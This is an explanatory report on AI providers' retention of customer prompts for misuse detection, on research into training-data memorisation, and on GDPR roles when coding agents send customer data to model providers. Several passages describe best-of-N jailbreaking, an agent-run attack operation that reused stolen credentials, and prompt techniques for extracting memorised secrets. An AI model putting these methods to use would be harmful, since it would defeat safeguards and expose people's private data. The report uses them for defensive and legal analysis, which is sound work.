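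Anthropic automatically deletes the text after 30 days unless it is investigating a safety problem or is legally required to keep it. Flagged content could be kept for up to two years, according to Hale (2026) in *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If automated systems flag one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they can't alter records each time they do.

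Microsoft, which sells access to the model through Foundry, restricted its own employees' use of it within days. Kanchwala reported in *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* that the restriction covered internal use of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, and that other Claude models under zero retention remained available.

### The argument for keeping the text

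Anthropic's case for keeping data rests on attacks that a filter can't detect by checking one request at a time. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. Suppose each variation has a 1 in 200 chance of working. With 500 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. A system that deletes each request after answering it couldn't detect the pattern across those attempts.

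Other attacks consist of requests that each look innocent. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of somebody who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, Anthropic's September 2026 threat report described a real operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

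Anthropic also argues that retention protects the customers themselves. Some misuse involves thieves who have stolen a business customer's Claude credentials, and the company says this is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. A firm whose agents leak credentials has reason to want such monitoring. But it is meant to detect misuse of the firm's Claude account, so it would probably miss the leak in the payment test, where an authorised developer's agent sends a database password while doing its job.

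The provider almost certainly needs some kind of memory. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it remembers something over time. OpenAI and Anthropic agree on this, but in August they disagreed about whether the provider itself has to hold the readable text.

### The customers' objection

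Many businesses accepted the safety argument but still couldn't use the models. Anthropic reports that when a large company adds another vendor that stores its data, it has to tell all its customers who the vendor is and update contracts. Banks, hospitals and law firms must also follow rules on who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug safety reports. Those rules don't allow Anthropic's reviewers to see it, however carefully chosen they are.

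The GDPR lets a processor store personal data for a controller under a suitable contract, and companies rely on this whenever they use cloud storage, so CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the law when it describes storage of this data as a violation. The harder question for the firm is whether Anthropic is still only a processor when it keeps a copy of 500 customers' records for a month to look for misuse of its models. That depends partly on whether the copy still serves the firm's purposes or has begun to serve Anthropic's.

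Anthropic expected the complaints. In an August risk report, it called the rule "a decision we believe will be unpopular with customers" and said the rule posed real risks to the business, especially if competitors did not do the same.

### Moving the records

OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which keeps the customer's content on infrastructure that the customer controls (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). OpenAI's automated systems examine related interactions together there. When they find a risk, OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert, investigates it with its own records, and can send OpenAI some of those records to appeal. OpenAI also described a version in which it stores the content itself, encrypted with keys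 that only the customer holds.

A day later Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let businesses hold the required records in their own cloud accounts. Popular AI (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, pointed out that changing where a mandatory copy is kept does not eliminate the copy.

Anthropic confirmed the plan on 1 September under the name Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) and said it had developed it with more than 100 customers. Customers can keep the activity data in their own storage at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, under their own encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of the data for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities. Alerts go to the customer, whose staff review them. Customer-owned storage,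 customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a firm that has signed up for EFS should check which it has turned on.

The designs compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Where the text is | Who can read it | Who handles an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic, or the cloud host on Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud | Approved reviewers, if automated systems flag it | Anthropic |
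| Private Safety Processing with zero retention | The customer's infrastructure | The customer | The customer investigates; OpenAI sees category and severity and may act on the account |
| Private Safety Processing with OpenAI's storage | OpenAI, under the customer's keys | The customer | As above |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | OpenAI, for flagged content | OpenAI's reviewers | OpenAI |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's cloud account | The customer | The customer |

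Under Anthropic's 30-day rule, the provider holds the text and must review it. Under EFS and the zero-retention form of Private Safety Processing, the customer does both. Gogia said of OpenAI's version that zero retention shifts the burden of investigation without removing it, and the same is true of EFS. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns security teams that they must now staff the alert queue.

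For the firm in the payment test, this means no employee of the provider can read the customer export. But the firm now has a store that holds the working text of all its agents' sessions, including the payment key, the database password and the 500 records. An attacker who got into that store would find in one place secrets that used to be scattered over many laptops and servers, and the firm alone would be accountable for the breach.

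The provider also loses some ability to check its own alerts. Suppose OpenAI's system mistakes the payment test's database commands for an intrusion, and OpenAI suspends the account. OpenAI's staff can't open the conversation to see the mistake, so the firm has to show it did nothing wrong by sending OpenAI at least part of the text it wanted to keep private. Gogia thinks the architecture is entirely feasible and that the difficulty is in verification.

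While it prepared EFS, Anthropic gave eligible customers temporary zero retention on Fable 5 and its successors for their internal business applications. This seems inconsistent with its claim that retention is essential. Anthropic probably judged that known banks and telecoms companies were unlikely to be the attackers, so it could accept a few months of weaker detection there. Attackers could still get in with stolen customer credentials, which Anthropic had given as a reason for retention. Anthropic reserves the right to change or withdraw the arrangement, and its real-time filters apply throughout.

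### What customers could use by December

EFS reached public beta in late November 2026 (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*; Pogorelec). Eligible organisations could use it through Anthropic's own platform, that platform's AWS version, Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, but not yet through Microsoft Foundry, where it was still to come. Amazon runs the monitoring on Bedrock, Google runs it on the deployments it manages, and the data never leave that company's environment.

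When the system finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which the firm's security team can retrieve from its storage or through an API. The case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to look up the conversation. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud company to store and move the data. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer, and they don't use the content to train models or classifiers.

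OpenAI had planned to start rolling out Private Safety Processing in September. By 23 November its API documentation listed zero retention with Private Safety Processing as an option for customers who set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements. The documentation also describes the version that uses OpenAI's storage, called Private Retention. OpenAI can move an approved customer to Private Retention for particular models after written notice, and it excludes the content from human review unless the law requires otherwise.

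OpenAI too can end zero retention for a model. Anthropic ended it for its strongest models as a class, then made exceptions for some customers. OpenAI keeps zero retention as the rule but reserves the right to make exceptions that deny it to a customer. A firm that chose OpenAI in August because it promised to keep offering zero retention should read the clause that allows these exceptions.

Little of this helped individuals and small companies. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Anthropic's June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use these models. Private Safety Processing does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

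### What training on a secret could do

Removing a password from a trained model is much harder than deleting it from a log, because training adjusts billions of numbers and no single one holds the password. The sure way to remove it is to retrain the model without that text. Until then, anyone who uses the model might be able to extract the password with the right prompt.

Language models do memorise this kind of data, and researchers have measured it since 2019. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu, Erlingsson and colleagues (2019) planted random number sequences in training text and tested how strongly a trained model preferred them to other sequences of the same form. They called the measure exposure. If *R* is the set of all possible sequences, and the model ranks the planted one at position *r* by likelihood, then

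exposure = log₂|*R*| − log₂ *r*

A random nine-digit number has a billion possible values, and log₂ of a billion is about 30. If the model ranks the true number first, *r* is 1 and the exposure is 30, the maximum, so an attacker who finds the likeliest number has found the secret. If the model has learned nothing about the number, it ranks somewhere in the middle and the exposure is around 1. The researchers gave a search method that finds the likeliest sequence far faster than trying all billion numbers, and used it to recover credit card and social security numbers from a small model trained on the emails of Enron, the collapsed energy company.

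Larger models behaved the same way. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr, Wallace and colleagues generated hundreds of thousands of samples from OpenAI's GPT-2, picked out 1,800 that looked memorised and confirmed 604 of them. These included people's names, phone numbers and addresses, and random 128-bit identifiers, which closely resemble access keys. Some of the passages had appeared in only one document in the training data.

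Models memorise repeated text much more readily. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models reproduced a sequence that occurred ten times in the training data about a thousand times more often than one that occurred once. This is a risk for anyone whose agent resends its whole conversation with every request. If a provider trained on raw logs of the payment test, the training data would include up to 37 copies of .env from one afternoon's work. The paper also found that deduplicating the data before training removes most of this effect, and 37 nearly identical requests are easy to spot.

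In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini, Hayase and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while the model began to output other text instead, some of it copied word for word from its training data. They collected more than 10,000 such passages for about $200. The training that made the model polite in conversation had hidden the memorised text without removing it.

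Coding tools have also output credentials. In *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me*, Huang, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) removed the credentials from 900 pieces of public code and asked GitHub Copilot to fill the gaps. It produced 2,702 strings in the correct format for a key. Most were probably invented, but at least 200 (7.4%) matched real secrets on GitHub. An attacker would still have to test which strings worked.

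Training data also contain credentials that still work. In February 2025 the security company Truffle Security scanned a December 2024 snapshot from Common Crawl, a free archive of the public web that many model developers use. It found 11,908 working keys and passwords across 2.76 million pages. About 63% of them appeared on more than one page, and one key appeared some 57,000 times. Developers filter such text before training, so the count applies to the raw data, not to what any given model learned.

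These extraction results all come from models that are now several generations old, and from text that was public or that researchers had chosen for the test. They show that a model can memorise a secret and reproduce it, but they don't measure how often a current model would do so with a secret from an agent's session. Such a secret would first have to pass through the provider's filters, and it might appear in only one customer's text.

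For the firm in the payment test, a business account should rule this out, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic trains on data from one without permission. If its developer had used a consumer account with training allowed, the firm could replace the payment key and the database password in a few minutes, which would make any copy inside a model worthless. But a copy of its 500 customers' names and home addresses could still do harm, because the firm can't change them.

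## Who is responsible under data protection law when an organisation runs the agent?

The firm in the payment test can't change its customers' addresses, but under the GDPR it has to answer for what happens to them. It is the controller of the 500 records, the developer acts under its authority, and the model provider is normally a processor working for the firm. The provider becomes a controller as well if it uses the records for a purpose of its own, such as training a model. Its role is much less clear when it keeps the records for a month to look for misuse. (The GDPR doesn't cover purely private or household use, so all of this concerns organisations.)

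### The test for controller and processor

Under Article 4 of the GDPR, a controller is whoever "determines the purposes and means" of processing personal data, alone or with others. A processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. Article 24 requires a controller to take suitable technical and organisational measures and to be able to demonstrate that its processing complies with the law. Under Article 28, it may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and it must have a binding contract that requires them to act only on its instructions. Article 29 puts the same limit on people who work under its authority, such as employees. If two controllers decide the purposes and means together, Article 26 requires them to agree openly on who will carry out which duties.

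The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, explains how to identify controllers and processors in its *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021). Under the guidelines, the roles depend on the facts and the parties can't negotiate them, although the contract is useful evidence when nobody has reason to doubt it. The EDPB suggests asking why the processing is taking place and who decided that it should. A company can be a controller for some operations and a processor for others, so each operation needs its own analysis.

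Who decides the "means" is harder to determine, because every processor makes some decisions about how to do its job. The EDPB therefore separates essential from non-essential means. Only a controller may decide the essential means, which are closely linked to the purpose and scope of the processing and include which data to process, whose data, for how long, and who gets access. A processor may decide non-essential means, which are practical matters like the choice of software or the details of security.

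The EDPB gives the example of an employer that hires a payroll company. The employer says whom to pay, how much, by what date, and how long to keep the data. The payroll company picks its software and decides which of its staff get access, but it is still a processor. The bank that pays out the wages is a controller, because it decides for itself which data it needs and how long to keep them.

In the payment test, the firm and the provider each made some of these decisions:

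| Decision | Kind | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Why handle the records at all | Purpose | The firm, to test its payments |
| Whose data | Essential means | The firm, when it exported 500 customers |
| Which data | Essential means | The firm put the export within the agent's reach; the model picked the file |
| How long to keep them | Essential means | The provider set 30 days; the firm accepted |
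| Who receives them | Essential means | The firm picked the provider; the provider picked its own reviewers and subcontractors |
| Hardware, software, detailed security | Non-essential means | The provider |

On a strict reading, the provider helped determine three of the four essential means and should count as a controller. According to an article in the National Law Review, supervisory authorities may label a processor a controller if the processor determines the type of personal data. That rule is awkward for agents because they are meant to find the relevant files themselves.

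Another of the EDPB's examples suggests a milder reading. A large cloud storage company offers everyone the same service, writes the terms alone, and presents them on a "take it or leave it basis". A business that stores its customers' data there is still the controller, because it chose that service for its own purposes. The cloud company is a processor as long as it stores the data solely for its customers, on their instructions, and does nothing with them for itself. By the same reasoning, a firm that accepts a provider's 30-day default has itself decided on 30 days. The model's choice of file also looks less important, since the firm set the task and put the export where the agent could reach it. (Whether a choice by the model can count as the firm's instruction is a separate problem.)

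The EDPB accepts this only if the processor gives the controller a detailed description of the service, and the controller actively approves it and can request changes. The processor can't later change the essential elements of the service without the controller's approval.

Anthropic's retention rule of June 2026 comes close to breaking that last condition, but it applied only to the new models. Anthropic was therefore offering a new service on new terms, which a customer could decline. An administrator who turns on retention to get the new model has approved the retention on the firm's behalf, probably without thinking of the customer export.

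### The payment test, party by party

**The firm.** Its best excuse would be that nobody there looked at the request, approved sending that file, or knew that the agent had opened it. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2023) in Case C-683/21 leaves little of this excuse. (The CJEU is the Court of Justice of the European Union.)

In spring 2020 Lithuania's public health centre commissioned an app to monitor people exposed to COVID-19, and 3,802 people used it. The centre never signed a contract with the developer, never acquired the app, handled none of the data and had not authorised its release in the app stores. The data protection authority fined the centre €12,000 and the developer €3,000 as joint controllers. The centre argued that the developer was the only controller, and the developer argued that it was only a processor.

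The CJEU held that the centre could still be a controller, because it had wanted the app for its own objective and had helped decide which questions the app asked. An organisation in this position is responsible for processing that others carry out on its behalf, unless it expressly objected before the app became public.

The firm in the payment test has a weaker case than the health centre, because it has a contract, it pays for the service, and its own developer started the agent. The closest it could come to an express objection is a rule in the agent's settings that bars the agent from the folder with the export. A firm without such a rule would have to argue that it objected silently.

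In the same judgment, the CJEU held that using personal data to test software counts as processing, whatever the reason for the test. The GDPR does not cover truly anonymous data or data about invented people. If the firm had tested its payments with 500 made-up customers, data protection law would not have applied even if the agent had sent the whole file to the provider. Replacing the names with codes would not be enough if someone could use other information to link the codes back to people.

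The CJEU also decided that an authority may fine a controller for what a processor does on its behalf, but only if the controller acted intentionally or negligently. The controller's management need not have known about it. A controller is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules, even if it never thought about them.

**The developer.** The EDPB presumes that employees who handle personal data as part of an organisation's activities do so under its control. The exception is an employee who takes the data for private purposes, such as setting up a company. A developer who carelessly lets an agent read a customer export is still working for the firm. The EDPB makes the firm responsible for preventing this, including by training its staff.

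The agent also sends the developer's own data. In Bolin's account of Codex, the first request contained a folder path with the user's name in it. The AEPD notes that agents tend to increase the processing of employees' data. It also considers a service a processor if the service links text to a particular user, for instance to remember the context, even if the text contains no personal information. The firm therefore needs a data processing agreement with the provider even if its agents never open a customer file.

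According to the AEPD's guide, an outside service, such as a model provider, acts as a processor when an agent sends it personal information as part of the customer's processing. The AEPD bases this on the role the service would have if a person had done the agent's work. For example, if a firm sent its customer list to an outside contractor to find a fault, the firm would be the controller and the contractor would be its processor.

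**The maker of the agent software** has the provider's role if it also runs the model. Otherwise, its role depends on what it receives. If the program runs on the firm's laptop and sends the maker nothing, the maker isn't involved in any processing. When the maker relays prompts, as Cline does for users of its own model services, it is a processor for the relaying. It is probably a controller for the usage statistics it collects about individual developers to improve its product.

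**The cloud host and the reseller.** A cloud host such as Amazon Bedrock takes the provider's place as processor. A reseller is also a processor, and each company behind it that runs a model is a sub-processor, which the reseller may use only with the firm's authorisation. One reseller quietly forwarded requests to an open marketplace. If those requests contained personal data, the reseller was choosing who received it. That choice is an essential means of processing, so there is a good case that the reseller became a controller for that disclosure. The sellers who logged the prompts and tried the passwords in them were plainly acting for themselves.

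**The payment company** receives customers' details when the test uses the payment key. The AEPD gives the example of a clinic whose agent contacts a patient's insurer to report treatment costs, and treats both organisations as controllers. Like the insurer, the payment company is probably a controller, because it decides for itself what data it needs to carry out a payment, as the bank does in the EDPB's example.

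**The 500 customers** have rights against the controller, including the right to know who gets their data. According to the AEPD, if an agent sends personal data to another company's AI service, the controller has to inform both the users and the people the data describe. They should also be told how long the recipient keeps the data. Few privacy notices written before 2025 are likely to mention that a coding agent might read the customer database.

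### What regulators have told organisations that use agents

The AEPD asks the most of the controller, which must design and document the data flows, identify the outside companies behind each system, and work out each company's role. The controller should also update its record of processing activities, the internal register that the GDPR requires, if the agent brings in new kinds of data, new recipients, new transfers abroad or new retention periods. If the agent and its model run entirely on the organisation's own equipment, the AEPD sees no further question of who is responsible.

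For the payment test, a complete map would include at least the model traffic, the software's background uploads, any plug-ins, and the searches that the provider runs on its own servers. Drawing it takes an afternoon with a direct contract but may be impossible with a reseller, as Dragos found when it tried to trace the routes. Many firms may not draw the map at all. Dr. Datenschutz's *IAPP Europe Congress 2026*, a German report from a privacy conference, notes that many companies already find it hard to keep track of the agents they use.

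When the risk to people is high enough, the AEPD also wants evidence beyond contracts and terms of service. It suggests running tests and studying incidents reported by other controllers. Cereblab's intercepting proxy and Dragos's canaries are examples of such tests.

The AEPD illustrates data minimisation, the duty to process no more data than the purpose requires, with an organisation that wants to know whether one employee is on an event's guest list. It could download the list and process everyone's data, or it could ask the organiser about that one person. A human or an agent could do the check either way, depending on how the controller has designed the task. A developer who gives an agent a one-sentence request to fix a test has not settled how much data the agent will process.

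The UK regulator, the ICO, is more tentative. Its *Tech futures* report on agentic AI, from January 2026, offers "early thoughts" and four possible futures, but doesn't settle who is controller and who is processor along the supply chain. It warns that organisations may be tempted to set overly broad purposes so that a general-purpose agent can do anything. Its examples of poor implementation include agents with access to databases they don't need for the task and agents that nobody can monitor or stop. The ICO planned workshops with industry and a consultation on automated decisions as next steps. The UK GDPR uses the same roles as the EU GDPR, but CJEU judgments from after 2020 don't bind UK courts.

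The EDPB has published no guidelines specifically on agents that would settle these roles. The EDPB's list of AI documents, *Artificial intelligence*, includes an opinion on AI models from December 2024 and joint opinions from 2026 on legislative proposals, one of which would simplify the EU's digital laws, including the GDPR. The closest it has come since is the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft from July. The draft covers data that companies collect from the public internet to train models, and leaves the companies' roles to a case-by-case analysis.

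Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the big technology companies in the EU, issued the newest statement on 4 December 2026. In its *Statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (2026), it reported that several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their agents could reach. The regulator told them that this was "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and did not comply with the GDPR. The companies, which it did not name, have committed not to do it.

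The Irish statement is also the first of these documents to discuss at length people who never chose the agent, such as someone who emails a user whose agent reads the inbox. The firm's 500 customers are in the same position. But the statement is about training, mostly on private communications, and it doesn't settle who is the controller when a business sends a file to a model to complete a task.

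Some academics see a more basic problem than missing guidance. Minssen, in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law*, argued in September 2026 that open-ended agents undermine assumptions the law depends on, including consent, purpose limitation and the line between personal and non-personal data. The payment test partly supports this. The purpose was clear enough, but nobody could have listed in advance which data the agent would process.

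### When a provider becomes a controller

Under Article 28(10), a processor that itself determines the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. According to the CJEU in Case C-683/21, responsibility shifts in this way when the processor uses the data for its own purposes, in a manner incompatible with the arrangements the controller made, or in a way that nobody could reasonably think the controller had consented to. Four things that providers do with prompts come under this rule, some more certainly than others.

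**Training** is the easiest case, because the provider is improving its model for its own purposes. If a provider trained on the customer export without permission, it would be a controller and in breach of its contract. If the firm had opted in, the provider would still be a controller for the training, and the firm would need a legal basis for handing over the records. That basis would be difficult to find, because the customers gave the firm their addresses to buy something.

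The CJEU dealt with a similar exchange in its *Judgment in Case C-40/17* (2019), known as Fashion ID after a German online clothes shop. The shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook whether or not they clicked it or had an account. The CJEU held that the shop could be a joint controller, with Facebook, of the collection and transmission of the data, but was not, in principle, a controller of what Facebook did with them afterwards. The shop had to inform visitors about the part it controlled and, where consent was necessary, obtain consent for that part only.

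The CJEU's reasoning depended on what each side gained. The shop's products became more visible on Facebook, and Facebook could use the data commercially. A firm that lets a provider train on its prompts in return for free or cheaper access to a model makes much the same exchange. Google offered this arrangement through unpaid Gemini accounts in the United States in 2025. Under the reasoning in Fashion ID, such a firm would be responsible for sending the 500 records, and the provider for training on them.

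**Product improvement.** Together AI kept samples of customers' prompts to test its software, which it says it was authorised to do. The CJEU's point that testing is processing applies to providers too. If a customer asks a provider to find out why a request failed, it seems reasonable to say that the provider's testing still serves the customer's purpose. That argument is much less convincing for a standing collection of many customers' prompts, which serves the provider's whole business. A contract clause can permit such a collection, but it doesn't turn the provider's purpose into the firm's.

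Claude Code's feedback command raises the same problem on a small scale. Suppose the agent keeps failing on the payment test and the developer runs the command to complain. The feedback includes the customer export, so Anthropic receives it again. The developer was working for the firm, so the firm has disclosed the records. Anthropic collects the feedback to improve Claude Code, so it is probably a controller for its copy. The firm can prevent this second disclosure by switching the command off.

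**Safety monitoring.** The firm has little say in Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its strongest models. Anthropic decided how long to keep the records and who could see them, in order to stop people from using its models for attacks. In this respect, Anthropic is more like the bank in the EDPB's example, which decides such matters for itself, than the payroll company. The AEPD also lists security, along with retraining models, among the purposes that may be unrelated to the customer's.

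A provider could answer that Article 28 itself obliges processors to keep data secure, and that a service can't be secure if nobody watches for abuse. It could add that the firm approved the monitoring when it chose the model, and benefits from it if someone steals its account. This argument fits monitoring for stolen credentials reasonably well. It fits less well when the provider examines the firm's own prompts for signs of weapons development, which the firm never asked it to do and which protects other people.

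The provider is probably best seen as a processor when it answers the request and a controller for the copy it keeps to check for misuse of its models. The EDPB makes a similar split for email. An email company is normally a controller for the traffic and billing data it needs to run the service, but not for what people write in their messages. The comparison is imperfect because a misuse monitor examines the messages. That goes well beyond carrying the text, which is a reason to treat the monitoring as the provider's own processing.

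If the provider is a controller, it isn't necessarily acting unlawfully. The AEPD accepts that security processing can rest on "legitimate interests", one of the GDPR's legal bases, if it is necessary and proportionate. The EDPB, discussing web scraping, says a controller relying on this basis must have a legitimate interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and check that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh it. Preventing serious cyberattacks would surely count as a legitimate interest. Necessity is harder to show now that OpenAI and Anthropic both offer designs that leave the text with the customer.

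Those designs also make the provider look more like a processor, because the firm stores the records and investigates the alerts. But the CJEU has held that an organisation can share responsibility for processing without access to the personal data. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI receives only a category and a severity level, but it decides what its systems look for and may take action on the firm's account. A regulator could find that this gives it enough influence to be a controller.

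**Uploads beyond instructions.** cereblab tested Grok Build with a consumer login. Suppose the software had instead uploaded a firm's whole project under a business account, although the firm had told the agent to read nothing. This would fit at least one of the CJEU's situations, and xAI would be a controller for the upload. xAI later stopped the uploads by changing its own servers, which is good evidence that it had determined the means of processing.

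Whether the firm would share responsibility depends on what it knew. In Fashion ID, the CJEU inferred that the shop had consented, at least implicitly, to the transmission, because it embedded the button for a commercial advantage. A firm would be in a similar position if it read about an upload in the documentation and left it on, but not if it had no way of knowing about the upload. Even then, it would have to explain why it thought the maker offered sufficient guarantees.

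A court order can also force a provider to keep data that its customer told it to delete, as happened to OpenAI in 2025. The GDPR allows a processor to depart from its customer's instructions if EU or member state law requires it, but makes no such exception for an American court's order. A European customer's processor could therefore be unable to obey both the order and the customer.

### Joint control, and the case against it

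The arguments so far assign each operation to a single controller. Alternatively, the firm and the provider could be joint controllers for some operations. The strongest support for this view comes from the CJEU's *Judgment in Case C-210/16* (2018), known as Wirtschaftsakademie. A German data protection authority had ordered an education company of that name to take down its Facebook page because nobody told visitors that Facebook used cookies to collect data on them. The company replied that it had no influence over what Facebook did.

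The CJEU held the company jointly responsible because it had set parameters, including its target audience, for the visitor statistics that Facebook produced, and so took part in determining the purposes and means of the processing. It made no difference that Facebook's terms were non-negotiable or that the company received the statistics only in anonymous form. The CJEU decided this case and Fashion ID under the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR, but the EDPB considers that the concepts have not changed.

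Under Case C-683/21, two organisations can be joint controllers even without an agreement between them, if their decisions complement each other and each decision has a tangible effect on the purposes and means of the processing. Their responsibility need not be equal and depends on each one's part in it.

A lawyer for the 500 customers could rely heavily on this, because the firm sets parameters too. It chooses the model, the workspace, the folders the agent can access and the privacy settings. The provider decides what its software adds to each request, how long to keep the text and what counts as suspicious. The month-old copy of the customer export would not exist without both sets of decisions.

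In Wirtschaftsakademie, the CJEU reasoned that its ruling would protect visitors' rights more completely, and that reason also applies here. Customers could exercise their rights against either company, and each company would need its own legal basis. A small firm also has less power than a large model provider. In *Comments on EDPB Guidelines 07/2020*, McAuley, Edwards and colleagues (2020) asked the EDPB to clarify how much influence technology providers have over purposes and means when power is so unequal. The EDPB's cloud storage example suggests that unequal bargaining power does not by itself make the supplier a controller.

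The argument against joint control is about purposes. According to the EDPB, joint controllers must take part together in determining the purposes as well as the means. When the provider's model fixes the payment test, the provider has no interest in the customer records beyond being paid for its work. The Lithuanian court made the same observation about the app's developer in C-683/21, but the CJEU did not decide the developer's role, so the point remains open. However, if wanting to be paid were enough to make a supplier a controller, most paid suppliers that handle personal data would be controllers.

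Two parties also don't become joint controllers just because neither could have done the processing without the other. The EDPB calls this an important criterion, but an employer can't run its payroll without its payroll company either, and that company is usually a processor. If the criterion were enough on its own, there would be hardly any processors left, and customers would lose the benefit of a supplier that may use their data only as the controller instructs.

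The analogy with Wirtschaftsakademie is also weaker than it looks. The education company in that case asked for the statistics and used them to promote itself, whereas the firm in the payment test never asked for a misuse monitor to read its prompts and gets no report on its customers from the monitor.

Joint control might not help the customers much. Suppose one of them asks the provider to delete her record. Unlike the firm, the provider doesn't know who she is, so it would have to search a month of prompts for her name and examine far more text than it otherwise would.

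The case against joint control seems stronger for the ordinary work of answering requests. Treating the provider as a separate controller better fits the copy kept for monitoring, because the provider alone decides what happens to that copy. Joint control is most plausible for the transmission itself, when the firm has knowingly accepted the provider's use of the data in return for a benefit, as the shop did in Fashion ID. However, none of these judgments concerned an AI model, and a regulator that wanted to hold both companies responsible would find enough support in them to do so.

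### Transfers, coded data and the AI Act

The GDPR restricts sending personal data outside the European Economic Area. Organisations usually rely on either a European Commission decision that the other country protects data adequately or standard contract clauses with the recipient. The Commission's 2023 decision on the United States covers only companies that have certified under it. A firm should check that its provider is certified and that the decision is still in force, since the CJEU struck down two earlier arrangements. The AEPD expects controllers to consider transfers before they adopt a service. That may not be enough with a reseller, since some prompts that Dragos sent to American hosts ended up with a Chinese lab.

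A firm that replaces its customers' names with codes may still have to tell them who receives their data. In the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), an EU body that deals with failing banks had sent coded comments from shareholders and creditors to the consultancy Deloitte. The CJEU held that coded data are not always personal data for everyone, because the coding may prevent the recipient from identifying anyone. But the body's duty to inform people depended on its own position when it collected the comments, so it had to tell them about Deloitte even if Deloitte could not identify them. The CJEU sent the case back to the lower court.

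That case applied the data protection rules for EU institutions, which closely follow the GDPR. On the same reasoning, a coded export might not be personal data for the model provider, but the firm would still have to tell its customers who receives the data. The protection from coding would also be easily lost, because the password to the database that holds the names is in the same conversation. If the agent queries that database, the names enter the working text.

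The EU's AI Act defines roles that don't match those in the GDPR. A "provider" develops an AI system or a general-purpose model and puts it on the market under its own name, while a "deployer" uses an AI system in its professional work. The firm is a deployer under the AI Act and a controller under the GDPR, and the company that supplies its agent can be both an AI Act provider and a GDPR processor. Most of a deployer's duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, and an agent that repairs a payment test isn't high-risk.

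If the firm used its agent to screen applicants, it would have to follow the supplier's instructions, assign people to oversee the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Those logs could contain applicants' personal data, for which the firm would be responsible as controller. The GDPR's duties already apply, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

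## What changes when the account is a private person's or an employee's own?

The GDPR puts no duties on a person who handles other people's data for purely private reasons. Suppose the developer in the payment test connects an agent to her own mailbox at home, on a subscription she pays for herself, and asks it which messages she still has to answer. The agent reads 600 messages from friends, relatives, her children's school and a doctor's surgery, and sends them to the model provider. She probably has no legal duty to tell any of the senders. The provider is still subject to the GDPR, but it is unclear what duties it has to people it has never dealt with. If she then uses the same subscription for work, the exemption for private use no longer covers her, and her firm is accountable for what the agent sends.

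### The household exemption

Under Article 2(2)(c), the GDPR does not apply to processing by an individual "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". According to Recital 18, in the law's explanatory preamble, such an activity has no connection to professional or commercial work and can include correspondence, keeping addresses and social networking.

The CJEU set limits on the exemption in two judgments under the 1995 directive, which had almost the same exemption. In Lindqvist (2003), a volunteer in a Swedish parish made web pages at home about herself and 18 colleagues. She gave some of their phone numbers and mentioned that one had hurt her foot and was working half-time. The CJEU held that the exemption covers only private and family life, so it does not cover publishing data on the internet, where an indefinite number of people can see them. It also held that the remark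 about the foot was health data, which the law protects more strictly.

In Ryneš (2014), a Czech man put a camera under the eaves of his house after strangers had repeatedly broken his windows. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. The recordings helped the police identify two suspects, one of whom challenged the filming. The CJEU read the exemption narrowly, stressing the word "purely", and held that the filming was not a purely household activity because the camera covered part of a public space. The man's interest in protecting his home could still be taken into account under the law.

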